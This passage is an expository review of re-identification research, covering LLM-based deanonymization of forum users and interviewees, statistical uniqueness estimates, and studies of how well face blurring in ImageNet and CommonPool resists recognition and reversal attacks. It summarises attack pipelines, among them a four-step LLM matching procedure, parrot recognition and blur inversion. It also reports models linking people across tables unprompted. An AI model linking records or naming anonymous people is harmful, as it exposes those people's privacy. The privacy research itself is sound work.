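All these studies count people who are unique in the data. To identify one of them, an attacker still has to learn where that person was at four particular times.

### Language models make the attack cheaper

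The Netflix attack needed two lists in the same format and someone able to write a matching algorithm. Most of what people reveal about themselves online is in ordinary prose. Until recently, tracing an anonymous author from such prose took a skilled investigator hours, but large language models can now do much of that work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, account handles and web links. A second model then searched the web to identify each author. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

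For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a procedure with four steps that parallel the Netflix algorithm.

1. A language model condenses each account's posts into a short profile.
2. A program computes an embedding of each profile and finds the 100 candidates closest to the target.
3. A language model reads those 100 profiles and picks the best one, or none.
4. A stronger model checks the choice and gives a confidence score, so that the attacker can discard weak matches.

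They used this procedure to search for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of its matches were right, it found 45.1 percent of the people. A version of the Netflix algorithm, adapted to compare employers, cities, programming languages and similar details, found 0.1 percent.

That comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because it was designed for ratings. Lermen and colleagues also tested both methods on film discussions from Reddit, splitting each person's posts into two profiles. At the same 99 percent threshold, the language models found 2.8 percent of people and the Netflix method found none. Success depended heavily on how much people had written. Among those who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both profiles, the language models found 17 percent.

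An attacker no longer needs a custom algorithm to match records in the Netflix data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave language models the data and plain instructions to compare films, star ratings and dates. Each search covered 1,000 subscribers, far fewer than in the original study. With two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 or 60.2 percent for the 2008 algorithm, depending on how closely the dates had to match. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the algorithm, at 53.3 percent. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97 percent of the time.

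Models can also link records when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question that required using both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77 percent of cases, and GPT-5 in 13 percent. An instruction to protect privacy cut these figures to 7 percent and zero, though the models then completed fewer of the ordinary tasks.

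In the most recent test, Wen and Li (2026, *AgentDoxx*) generated 822 interviews about work from the public biographies of real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked models to name each person using web search. The five best set-ups named 47 to 48 percent of the people, taking between 41 seconds and about four minutes on average. When the six strongest set-ups expressed high confidence, they were right 89 to 97 percent of the time. Three models could name 15 to 28 percent of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

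Wen and Li also tested the standard remedy, software that masks names, places and organisations, on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already named. After masking, at least one of 12 model set-ups still named the subject in 85 percent of them. Phrases the software does not look for, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time, still identified people. Rewriting text may not help much either. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a company could link anonymous chatbot conversations by the same author, with more than 40,000 candidates to choose from. Programs that reword a user's messages made almost no difference to the success rate.

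The captions in a collection such as CommonPool and the pages behind its links are free text with no common format, so the 2008 algorithm would have had little to compare. A language model can read this text as it is, which removes one practical obstacle to re-identification.

The cost per person named depends on how much the targets have revealed. At $1 to $4 an attempt and a 67 percent success rate, each correct name in the Hacker News test cost roughly $1.50 to $6. But those people had publicly linked their accounts, and Lermen and colleagues accept that they were probably easier to find than most. Wen and Li searched 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4 percent. At the same price per attempt, each match would cost between $29 and $116, still far less than hours of an investigator's time.

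### Whether the demonstrations overstate the risk

Some statisticians and companies think studies like these make de-identified data look more dangerous than it is. One of their arguments is that if a release covers only some of the population, a record that fits one person may belong to somebody else, so everyone in it can plausibly deny a match. Barth-Jones made this point about Governor Weld, and the de-identification specialist Khaled El Emam has also disputed such findings.

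Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, set out to measure how plausible the denial is. Suppose the probability that a random person has a given combination of details is p, and the population has n people. Someone with that combination is the only one who has it with probability

ξ = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

and a match to that person is correct with probability

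κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

κ is higher than ξ because an attacker facing two or three people with the same details may still pick the right one by luck. The difficulty is in estimating p for combinations so rare that a sample may contain only one example. Rocher and colleagues fit a statistical model to the sample that captures how common each value is and how the details vary together. They tested it on 210 populations for which they had the full data. When the model learned from a 1 percent sample and rated someone more than 95 percent likely to be unique, it was wrong about 7 percent of the time on average.

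The model gives a 58 percent chance that Weld was unique and a 77 percent chance that Sweeney's match was correct. These figures do not account for the voter list, which had already ruled out the other registered men. If the hospital data had also recorded that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 percent. Rocher and colleagues calculate that 15 demographic details would make 99.98 percent of people in Massachusetts unique.

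This is a good answer to the argument from incomplete data, at least when a release contains many details. When it contains few, the denial can remain plausible, as the 77 percent for Weld suggests. The model does not address a different objection, that real attackers rarely know 15 details about a stranger. Researchers often give the attacker facts taken from the record to be found, and success rates drop when the facts come from elsewhere. Narayanan and Shmatikov singled out 99 percent of subscribers using ratings copied from the release, but found only two matches among a few dozen IMDb users. The best models in Wen and Li's study named nearly half the people in the invented interviews, while the search of real interviews matched 3.4 percent. Cohen's search for edX students on LinkedIn had a similarly low success rate.

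Researchers also tend to start with promising cases. Ko and colleagues had a model with web access examine search histories that the internet company AOL had published in 2006 without names. The model identified ten people, and the researchers found public evidence to support each match. But they had picked 40 histories from about 1.6 million because those users kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the model would identify a typical AOL user.

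Some linkages that sound alarming work poorly in practice. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* predicted physical traits from photographs and looked for genomes that matched them. The success rate was low, and using people's actual traits instead of the predicted ones improved it only a little, because the traits did not distinguish people well enough. This result has little bearing on face recognition, which compares one picture of a face with another.

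Results like this support a case-by-case approach, in which a publisher estimates the risk of each release and shares the data if the risk is low enough. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes one way to estimate that risk for health records. The method builds an artificial population from the data, draws a sample from it, and calculates how often an attacker matching records in the sample to people in the population would be right. The estimate still depends on the publisher's choice of quasi-identifiers, and in the Netflix data any film could have been one.

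The low success rates are real, but they are averages. Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote in their 2008 paper that the question was whether the release could harm any subscriber, not whether the average subscriber cared about privacy. The average rates also describe an attack by a stranger looking for anyone he can identify. A colleague, a former partner or an employer already knows far more about one particular person, so the 99 percent figure is more relevant to that kind of attacker.

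A low re-identification rate may also rise later, because a publisher cannot take back data that others have copied. The AOL histories were 20 years old when a language model connected ten of them to names. Before any masking, GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, named 42 percent of the people in the 143 interviews used to test masking. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95 percent of them at its highest reasoning setting.

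In their 2019 retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov recommend that data holders should have to show that nobody can link their data to individuals, rather than critics having to show that someone can. They write that attacks improve with time and that people who design privacy protections often underestimate how much auxiliary data exists. Shmatikov had by then also worked on recognising blurred faces. The two see one use for de-identification, which is to "keep honest people honest". Inside a company that also controls and logs access, it can reduce the temptation for employees to look up people they know, but someone who has downloaded a public dataset faces no such controls.

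## Three views of what face blurring achieves

People who build or study image datasets disagree about what blurring faces achieves. Some regard it as an easy safeguard, proportionate to the risk (the *safeguard view*). Others think it repeats the mistake of treating records as anonymous once names are deleted (the *linkage view*). Others object to collecting pictures of people without asking them, which happens before any blurring (the *collection view*). One person can hold more than one of these views. Hong and colleagues, who audited CommonPool, argue for both the linkage view and the collection view, while Yang and colleagues recommend blurring but concede part of the linkage view.

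### A cheap and proportionate safeguard

The case for blurring starts with ImageNet's bystanders, many of whom don't know they are in a dataset. If a model can learn what a chair looks like equally well with the sitter's face blurred, then leaving the face visible exposes the sitter without improving the model. Yang and colleagues tested whether models can learn equally well from images with blurred faces.

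To find the faces, the researchers first ran Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, on all 1,431,093 images, which took about a day and cost $1,500. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then corrected the boxes, 50 images at a time. In three of every 50 images, the researchers had deliberately drawn the boxes wrong. A worker who missed two of these had to start again from the first image.

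This process found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images. The share of images with a face ranged from 97.5 percent for bridegrooms to 0.1 percent for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish. In 106 of the 1,000 categories, more than half the images had a face.

Two graduate students then checked 1,000 images from 20 categories that they expected to be difficult. In the ten mammal categories, the detector had marked 104 animal faces as human, and the workers reduced that number to 20. In the other ten, which were categories with many people, such as volleyball and balance beam, the detector had missed 43 faces, and 19 still had no box after the workers had finished, which left them exposed. Errors should be much rarer across the whole of ImageNet.

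To measure how much accuracy is lost by hiding faces, Yang and colleagues trained 15 neural network designs on three versions of ImageNet: the original, one with blurred faces, and one with a grey patch over each face. They tested each network on the version it had trained on, and repeated each run three times. The table gives the averages. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first guess, and top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct category is among its five best guesses.

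| Version of ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 89.1% |
| Faces blurred | 69.4% | 88.6% |
| Faces covered | 69.1% | 88.4% |

Yang and colleagues put the overall loss of accuracy at no more than 1.0 percent. This holds for blurring with every design and on both measures, but covering the faces lowered top-1 accuracy by up to 1.2 points for some designs.

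A company might well train a model on blurred images and then use it on unblurred ones. In a separate test of that arrangement, blurring the training images lowered top-5 accuracy by an average of 0.67 percentage points.

The loss is concentrated in objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. In those categories, faces cover 25 to 31 percent of the object's area. Across categories, accuracy fell by 0.3 points where the blur covered less than 1 percent of the picture and by 4.0 points where it covered at least 8 percent.

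With blurring, top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most of those photographs show no human face. These changes had little to do with faces. The two breeds look so alike that a network's preference between them is close to arbitrary, and blurring happened to shift it towards huskies. Top-5 accuracy barely changed for either breed.

Developers also train a network on ImageNet and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images for another task. Yang and colleagues tried four such tasks. Blurring made little difference to recognising objects, recognising scenes, or finding objects in a picture, and the network found people just as well as it did without blurring.

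The fourth task was to judge attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses from portraits of celebrities. Six of eight designs did about as well or better after training on blurred images, and the other two scored 3 to 5 points lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks pick up general visual features from ImageNet and learn about faces only during fine-tuning, which here used 5,000 portraits with visible faces. If so, blurring has little effect on how well a developer's final product analyses faces, but it also does not stop anyone from turning a network trained on blurred pictures into a face-analysis system.

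CommonPool's curators blurred faces for privacy, and in *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) they rely on Yang and colleagues' finding that blurring has little effect on performance. They also trained CLIP models on two selections of image-caption pairs, with and without blurring. With blurring, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 20.9 to 19.6 percent for one selection and from 28.7 to 28.2 percent for the other. The average over all the competition's tests fell by 0.3 points in both cases. The curators called the effect negligible, which is fair for the averages but less so for the larger ImageNet drop, which is about 6 percent of a low score.

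The curators also warned that blurring may harm image generators more, since these sometimes have to produce faces. They accepted this risk because their competition was mainly about recognising and retrieving images.

Hong and colleagues quote them as wanting to "prevent making sensitive content more accessible", which is a modest aim. The pictures were already on the web, so on this reasoning a dataset only has to avoid adding much to people's existing exposure and does not have to withstand every attack. Blurring by default is a reasonable way to pursue that aim, especially if the alternative is distributing the same pictures with every face visible.

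Yang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding faces gives no formal guarantee of privacy, and that both people and programs may still recognise someone by height or clothing. The main harm they foresee from their work is that others will mistake blurring for a guarantee. They chose simple methods partly because more elaborate ones, which alter an image to fool a particular recognition program, offer no guarantee either. They still want blurring to become a standard step in building datasets.

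The study did not test how well blurring hides people, and left that question to earlier research. It is strong evidence that blurring does little harm to the performance of models that recognise objects, but whether blurring is proportionate also depends on how much protection it provides.

The price was also low because the dataset was small. At the rate Yang and colleagues paid, running Rekognition on CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would cost about $13 million, not including human correction of the boxes. CommonPool's curators used a free detector and published its boxes uncorrected. They had compared the two detectors on a small sample and knew that the free one missed more faces.

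### The deleted name again

The Group Insurance Commission deleted the details a human reader would have used to identify a patient, but Sweeney identified one by matching the remaining data to voter records. People who hold the linkage view think face blurring follows the same pattern. They argue that someone who can't tell who is in a blurred photograph wrongly assumes that nobody can.

An attacker with a gallery of known faces can blur them in the same way and train a program to tell the results apart. To identify a blurred face, the program only has to work out which known face would look most like it after blurring. It doesn't have to restore the hidden face or see it as a person does. Vitaly Shmatikov, who had helped to re-identify the Netflix subscribers, published attacks on obfuscated images with Richard McPherson and Reza Shokri in 2016.

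Information other than the face may also identify a person. Hong and colleagues point to hair, posture, other images of the same person, and captions that give a name. CommonPool's table also includes a CLIP embedding for every image, which someone looking at the pictures would not notice. The curators computed the embeddings in the same stage as the face boxes, so apparently from unblurred pictures. A user who blurs every face on downloading the images would still have embeddings of the originals. Experiments are needed to determine whether these contain enough information to identify a private individual.

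Believing that data is safe can also make people more willing to share it. The commission and Netflix both released their records believing they were safe. Hong and colleagues argue that flawed de-identification gives dataset builders a false sense of having complied with the law, while the people in the data remain exposed. They add that at CommonPool's size, a failure rate of 0.1 percent affects millions of images. Blurring could therefore leave people worse off if it persuades builders to publish images they would otherwise have withheld or restricted. If the builders would have published the images anyway, even imperfect blurring is an improvement. There is no direct evidence of what CommonPool's curators would have done without blurring.

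The weakness of the linkage view is that its analogy with written records does not show how often attacks on blurred photographs would succeed. Hong and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify the people whose faces were blurred in CommonPool. The attacks on written records also worked far better for someone who already knew the target than for a stranger, and the same may be true of photographs.

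### The wrong step

According to the collection view, something would still be wrong even if blurring worked perfectly, because somebody took these people's pictures for a purpose they never agreed to.

Hong and colleagues argue that governing a widely used dataset may be more effective than dealing one by one with the models trained on it. They compare the dataset to a root and the models to leaves. One table of links supplies many developers, and each developer's models may have many users. A woman who finds her photograph in CommonPool would have to write to every developer who downloaded the dataset, and there is no list of them.

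They also argue that the people concerned never had a real chance to consent. Much of the material in CommonPool is older than today's popular image generators and chatbots. The dataset's distributor offers a tool that lets people remove their own data, but they can use it only if they already suspect they are in the dataset.

Some people have since withdrawn their pictures, or the sites have done so. When Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million images in April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links failed. In about a fifth of those failures, the site refused permission. An estimated 50 million images in the full collection come from a single site that now asks visitors to log in. People who downloaded CommonPool earlier may still have the withdrawn pictures, and blurring the faces does not delete those copies.

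The legal scholars Solove and Hartzog (2025), in *The Great Scrape*, make a broader case against *scraping*, the automated extraction of data from websites. They find it at odds with eight principles that underlie privacy law:

- fairness
- individual rights and control
- transparency
- consent
- stating a purpose and keeping to it
- collecting no more than necessary
- controls on passing data to others
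- security

Much of their argument is about context. People decide what to post based on who they expect will see it and why, and scrapers disregard those expectations. They don't think a picture is free to take just because it is publicly visible. One of their examples is Clearview AI, a company that scraped more than three billion images to build a face recognition system for the police.

Solove and Hartzog write about scraping in general, but their list helps show what even perfect blurring could and could not do. A builder who blurred every face would keep less personal data, and a leak would do less harm. But the people in the pictures would still not have been told about the collection or its purpose, and they would not have consented to it.

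The collection view has difficulty explaining what a person has lost if nobody can ever recognise her in the dataset. Hong and colleagues themselves accept that a strong enough blur might take an image outside the legal definition of personal data. One reply is that CommonPool's script has to fetch the original photograph before it can blur the face, so collection comes first, although this exposes the photograph only briefly on each user's computer. Another is that people may reasonably object to a company using their picture as raw material, whether or not they are recognisable. This is a moral claim that no measurement of blurring could refute.

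As an alternative, Hong and colleagues recommend asking people for permission, and give the example of Mozilla Common Voice, which collects speech recordings from volunteers. They do not name a photograph collection built this way that comes near CommonPool's size. Solove and Hartzog oppose a complete ban on scraping, because search engines, journalists and researchers depend on it. They want the law to require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage scraping that serves the public interest, and restrict harmful or risky uses. A dataset for academic research might meet that standard, and a supporter of blurring could argue that blurred faces should count in the dataset's favour.

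### How far the precedent fits

The linkage view depends most on the comparison with written records. The table sets the parts of a linkage attack side by side.

| Part of the attack | Hospital and Netflix records | Photograph with a blurred face |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A patient's visits, or a subscriber's ratings | An image with its caption and web address |
| Removed identifier | The name, deleted from every row | The face, blurred wherever the detector found it |
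| Quasi-identifiers | ZIP code, birth date and sex, or films, stars and dates | Traces of the face, hair, build, clothes, companions, place, caption |
| Auxiliary data | A voter list, or public film ratings | A gallery of named faces, social media posts, other pictures of the same event |
| Matching method | Looking for equal values, or scoring similar ones | Comparing embeddings, or having a person or a language model weigh the clues |
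| What the attacker learns | A diagnosis, or the subscriber's other ratings | Where the person was, with whom and doing what |

The comparison works less well in some respects. First, the insurer kept Weld's named record to itself, whereas CommonPool's table usually still leads to the unblurred photograph, so anyone with the table can look up what the blur hides. Supporters of blurring can instead argue from the same fact that a blurred copy reveals nothing new, because the photograph was already public. Hong and colleagues would answer that scattered information gives people some protection because it is hard to find, and that gathering it in one place removes this protection.

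A photograph also has no fixed list of attributes. Netflix's data had a column for every film, so Narayanan and Shmatikov could calculate how many subscribers resembled one another. Researchers have tried to draw up lists for images, and Yang and colleagues cite one project that marked 42 kinds of private detail, including faces, names and addresses. But a new program may extract something that nobody thought to list, such as a street's location from the shape of its roofs. Nobody can therefore calculate k for a photograph. Researchers can only test particular attacks, and a later attack may succeed where those failed.

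A photograph may contain many more details than a hospital record but fewer that an attacker can look up. A person's birth date stays the same in every database for life, while a red coat matches only pictures from the days or years when its owner wore it.

Someone who downloads CommonPool can examine each image and caption, but someone who only uses a model trained on it cannot. Hong and colleagues note that personal information in training data does not necessarily leak from the model. The bystander in the bicycle photograph could therefore be exposed to people who have the dataset but safe from people who have only the model. Yang and colleagues observe that there is no point in preventing people from inferring ImageNet's data from a model, because researchers can obtain the data directly. When a company keeps its training set secret, however, the model may be all that outsiders ever see.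 The definitions of k-anonymity and ℓ-diversity apply to released tables, so they cannot measure the risk that a model will leak personal information.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, most directly about what a blurred face still reveals. If recognition programs do little better than guess, blurring achieves what its supporters want, at least for the face. If they can still match the blurred face to a gallery, blurring mainly protects against human viewers. The rest of the image matters as much, because even a perfect blur does little for a person whose caption, clothes or surroundings identify her. Nobody can yet tell from the studies of written records how common such people are. The value of blurring also depends on how many faces the detector misses, since those stay unblurred.

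Whether blurring protects people from a model's users, as well as from those who hold the dataset, depends on what the model learns from the blurred pictures. Blurring also may not be the best method. If covering a face or replacing it with an artificial one protects people better with similar drawbacks, supporters of safeguards should prefer it.

Two people could agree on all these measurements and still disagree about blurring, because they apply different standards. Supporters of the safeguard view compare a blurred dataset with the same dataset unblurred, and count any reduction in risk as a gain. Supporters of the linkage view ask whether an attacker could still identify someone in the blurred dataset, much as Narayanan and Shmatikov asked whether Netflix's release could harm any subscriber. Supporters of the collection view ask whether the people pictured agreed to be in the dataset,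 or whether the collector had another good justification for collecting the pictures.

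## Whether a blurred face can still be recognised

Most people cannot tell who is behind a heavily blurred face, but a program may be able to if it only has to choose among known candidates. Picking one person out of 530 takes about nine yes-or-no facts, compared with 33 for picking one out of everyone alive. How well blurring protects someone therefore depends on how much information about the face is left, whether a program can extract it, and how many candidates there are.

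### What blurring removes

One can describe a photograph of a face as a sum of waves of light and dark. Broad waves make up the shape of the head and the shadows around the eyes, and fine waves make up eyelashes and wrinkles. A Gaussian blur of radius σ multiplies the strength of each wave by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the number of times the wave repeats per pixel. Fine waves have a large f, and because f is squared inside the exponential, they fade much faster than broad ones. The table shows what a blur with a radius of 10 pixels does to waves that originally swing 50 grey levels above and below the average, on the usual scale of 256 levels.

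| The wave repeats every | Share that survives | Grey levels left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 pixels | 73% | 37 |
| 40 pixels | 29% | 15 |
| 30 pixels | 11% | 6 |
| 20 pixels | 0.7% | 0.4 |

CommonPool's script would use this radius if the largest face box in a picture had a diagonal of 100 pixels, so a square box would be about 71 pixels wide. The 40-pixel wave covers a little over half that width. Features of that size, such as the contrast between the eye region and the cheeks, remain easy to measure, while the line of an eyelid disappears. The same broad features survive in a higher-resolution photograph of the same scene, because the script's radius grows with the size of the face in pixels.

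The formula never gives a factor of zero. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) points out that blurring in exact arithmetic therefore loses no information, and that anyone who knows the radius can undo it by dividing each wave by its factor. Image files, however, store brightness in whole-number levels, and after blurring the 20-pixel wave swings by only 0.4 of a level. To restore it, a program would have to multiply it by about 139, which would also turn a rounding error of half a level into an error of almost 70 levels. Most of that detail is lost, but some may still be recoverable because rounding errors at different pixels partly cancel out when a program combines many pixels.

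Pixelation loses information even in exact arithmetic, because countless different faces produce the same block averages. Mahloujifar and colleagues illustrate this by noting that pixelating an already pixelated picture changes nothing, so the pixelated picture is itself one of the pictures that could have produced the blocks. No calculation can pick out the true face from the blocks alone. But a face 224 pixels square, divided into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, still keeps 196 brightness values, which are far too few to rebuild the face but may be plenty to identify it among 530 people.

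### How attackers adapt to the blur

The simplest attack compares the blurred face with a gallery of sharp photographs. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) calls this *naive recognition*. It usually fails when the blur is heavy, because the program was trained to tell people apart by details that the blur removes.

Latanya Sweeney, whose work on hospital records led to k-anonymity, also studied faces. In 2005 she, Elaine Newton and Bradley Malin described a stronger attack, *parrot recognition*, in which the attacker obfuscates the gallery of known faces in the same way as the target picture before the program compares them. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (Croft, Sack and Shi, 2021) describes an extension of this attack that trains a neural network on obfuscated photographs labelled with names, so that the network learns which traces of each face survive.

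An attacker can also try to restore the face before recognising it, using a program trained on pairs of sharp and obfuscated pictures of the same face. The training pictures do not have to include the target. The attacker compares the program's output with sharp photographs, so they can use an existing face search engine.

An attacker who uses parrot recognition or tries to restore the face needs to produce the same kind of blur. This is easy for CommonPool because the blurring script is public and the table lists the face boxes.

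### Recognising people the program has trained on

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov carried out the best-known parrot attack in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016). They started with 400 black-and-white portraits, ten each of 40 people. They turned the portraits into videos, uploaded these to YouTube and blurred the faces with YouTube's own tool. They had no access to the tool's settings but didn't need it, because they could blur as many training pictures as they liked. They then trained a neural network on eight blurred portraits of each person and tested whether it could identify the people in the other two.

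McPherson and colleagues' model identified the person in a blurred portrait correctly 57.75 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for unblurred portraits and 2.5 percent for random guessing. The correct name was among its first five guesses 85.75 percent of the time. The researchers report that they could not identify the same blurred faces by eye.

They also tested pixelation on photographs of 530 celebrities, converted to greyscale and scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the network identified 57.56 percent of the faces correctly, compared with 75.49 percent on clear photographs. Random guessing would have been right 0.19 percent of the time.

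These results date from 2016, and the networks were simple even then. They still show that a picture can contain enough information to identify someone even when people can't recognise them. But the celebrity network trained on 60,733 photographs, about 115 per person, and few private individuals have that many labelled pictures online. Some of its success may also have come from lighting and hairstyle rather than the face, since these are often the same in pictures of a celebrity taken at one event.

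Hao, Güera and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, compared the different attackers on photographs from the same celebrity collection, this time in colour and 128 pixels square. The table gives the share of faces that one of their networks named correctly, which was between 85 and 89 percent for sharp photographs.

| Attack | Heaviest blur tested | Pixelation, 15-pixel blocks | Pixelation, 35-pixel blocks |
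|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: trained on sharp photographs only | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Trained on other kinds of obfuscation | 43.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Parrot: trained on the same obfuscation | 79.8% | 64.3% | 32.3% |
| Restored first, then recognised | 36.7% | 4.3% | 0.6% |

The heaviest blur lowered the parrot attack's score by less than ten points. An attacker who had trained on pixelated faces and a different smoothing filter, but never on that kind of blur, still identified 43 percent of the faces. Testing only the naive attack would miss this, because all three methods worked almost perfectly against it.

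The largest blocks left only nine colours per picture, and the parrot attack still identified almost a third of the people. Croft and colleagues write that such an attack can completely defeat pixelation. Hao and colleagues' results are less absolute, because larger blocks clearly made people harder to identify, but they don't support the idea that a picture is safe once it no longer looks like a face.

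The restoring attack was weaker here, but the attacker needs less to carry it out. Hao and colleagues trained the restoration program on one group of people and tested it on another, so it could not have memorised the faces it was restoring. The recognition network did have photographs of the people in the test group, but only sharp ones.

### Restoring faces the program has never seen

In the Fantômas study, published in its final form in 2024, Todt and colleagues tested whether 15 ways of hiding a face could be reversed. For each method, they trained a separate restoration program on photographs of 4,500 celebrities. They then tried to identify 300 other celebrities by matching their images against a gallery of about 20 sharp photographs of each person. Eleven of the methods, including blurring and pixelation, were at least partly reversible, meaning that people were easier to identify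 after restoration than before it.

Todt and colleagues distinguish two ways of restoring a face. *Inversion* undoes the operation that obscured it. One method in the study cut the face into tiles and shuffled them in a fixed order, and a program that had learned the order could put them back almost perfectly. *Reconstruction* fills gaps based on what faces generally look like. For example, if one eye is visible, the program can usually infer the colour of the other.

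They give three reasons why so many methods failed. Blurring and pixelation average the identifying information without removing it. Other methods, such as a black bar over the eyes or random grey dots over half the pixels, leave part of the face untouched. Some methods also have a mathematical guarantee that doesn't stop an attacker from telling two people apart. The guarantee for the grey dots, for example, only concerns two images that differ in a single pixel. The four methods that resisted restoration either generated a new face or averaged the face with other people's, and at most 15 percent of their faces were identifiable after restoration.

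For blurred faces, Todt and colleagues found that restoration worked better than blurring the gallery. Hao and colleagues had the most success with their parrot attack, but they retrained the recognition network on blurred faces, while Todt and colleagues used ready-made recognition programs and changed only the pictures in the gallery. An attacker who can retrain the recogniser should probably do so, and one who has to rely on an existing search engine should restore the face first.

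Todt and colleagues also varied what the attacker knew. A restoration program trained on a different blur radius did worse the further that radius was from the one used on the images. Training on computer-generated faces instead of real ones mattered less, and the attack still worked for most methods. An attacker therefore needs to know how the faces were blurred, but can learn to reverse the blur without photographs of real people.

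In a smaller experiment, 98 people judged whether pairs of photographs, one obfuscated and one sharp, showed the same person. Recognition programs given restored versions generally did better than the people, but for most methods the gap was small. People who have a photograph to compare with may therefore recognise obfuscated faces better than McPherson and colleagues' failure to identify faces by eye suggests.

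### How these blurs compare with CommonPool's

The success rates above do not apply directly to CommonPool, whose script blurs far more heavily. Hao and colleagues' heaviest blur had a radius of about 5 pixels on pictures 128 pixels wide. CommonPool's script would use a radius of about 18 pixels for a face box that wide. Todt and colleagues blurred faces 224 pixels wide by averaging over a window that reached at most 14 pixels in each direction. For a face box of that width, the script would use a radius of about 32 pixels.

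By the formula above, Hao and colleagues' blur keeps 29 percent of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, or about six times across the face. At CommonPool's radius, only waves that repeat less than twice across the face keep that much. This leaves roughly the distribution of light and dark, the skin tone and the outline of the hair. The nine-colour pictures show that so little detail can still help to tell 530 celebrities apart, but it is unlikely to give 80 percent accuracy.

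The comparison holds only for the largest face in a picture. The script can leave a passer-by's small face mostly unblurred, so an attacker may not need to adapt to the blur.

### Running the blurring program backwards

In the newest of these blurring tests, Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta attacked the method that CommonPool's script follows, using code that Yang and colleagues wrote for ImageNet. Their attack needs no training pictures.

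1. Start with random noise as a guess at the original picture.
2. Run the guess through an exact copy of the blurring program, including its rounding and the blending at the edge of the mask.
3. Measure how far the result is from the blurred picture.
4. Adjust the guess slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat 5,000 times.

For faces, the researchers ran the reconstruction 30 times from different starting points and averaged the results. They published a few example reconstructions but did not measure how often a program could identify the people, because they considered such a test unethical. Instead, they measured success on digits by counting how many a program trained on sharp digits could read before and after the attack. That program could read 94.5 percent of the sharp house numbers and 98.8 percent of the sharp handwritten digits.

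| Images | Obfuscation | Read correctly before the attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Blur, radius 1/10 of the diagonal | 56.8% | 84.2% |
| House numbers | Blur, radius 1/7 of the diagonal | 29.6% | 55.4% |
| House numbers | Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks in all | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Handwritten digits | Blur, radius 1/10 of the diagonal | 47.8% | 79.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Blur, radius 1/7 of the diagonal | 12.9% | 58.8% |
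| Handwritten digits | Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks in all | 23.5% | 23.4% |

ImageNet and CommonPool use a blur radius of a tenth of the diagonal. The attack recovered much of what this blur had hidden but nothing that pixelation had hidden, as expected from the arithmetic. Pixelation did less well against a parrot attack, in which a program trained on pixelated house numbers read 55 percent of them, while one trained on blurred versions read 84 percent.

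These results show that the blurring method leaves recoverable detail in the picture, but they are much weaker evidence that a blurred face can be recognised. There are only ten digits, and a few broad strokes distinguish them, while two faces can differ mainly in details that the blur removes. The attacker also has to know the exact program, the blur radius and the blurred area. CommonPool's published script and face boxes provide most of this information, but saving the blurred copy as a JPEG adds small errors that would probably make the attack less effective.

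Reversing the blur would be useful only for pictures whose originals are no longer online, because a blurred copy on somebody's disk may then be the best surviving record.

Other recent work suggests that an average success rate can hide differences between groups. In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500 experiments on seven ways of hiding faces, including pixelation. Some methods protected people of one gender or race better than others, and these differences depended more on the hiding method and the recognition program than on the set of photographs.

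### A convincing face may be the wrong one

Face restoration programs can turn a blurred face into a sharp, natural-looking portrait by replacing the detail that the blur removed with detail learned from the faces they trained on. A sharp portrait is therefore not evidence that the program has recovered the person's face.

Developers of programs that restore blurred faces acknowledge that the added detail can turn a face into somebody else's, a risk called *identity drift*. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) describes a system for surveillance pictures in which the subject's eyes are less than 30 pixels apart. One program removes noise and blur, and a second adds the missing fine detail, a step the paper calls hallucination. To limit identity drift, the second program starts from the partly restored picture instead of random noise, which limits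 how much detail it can invent.

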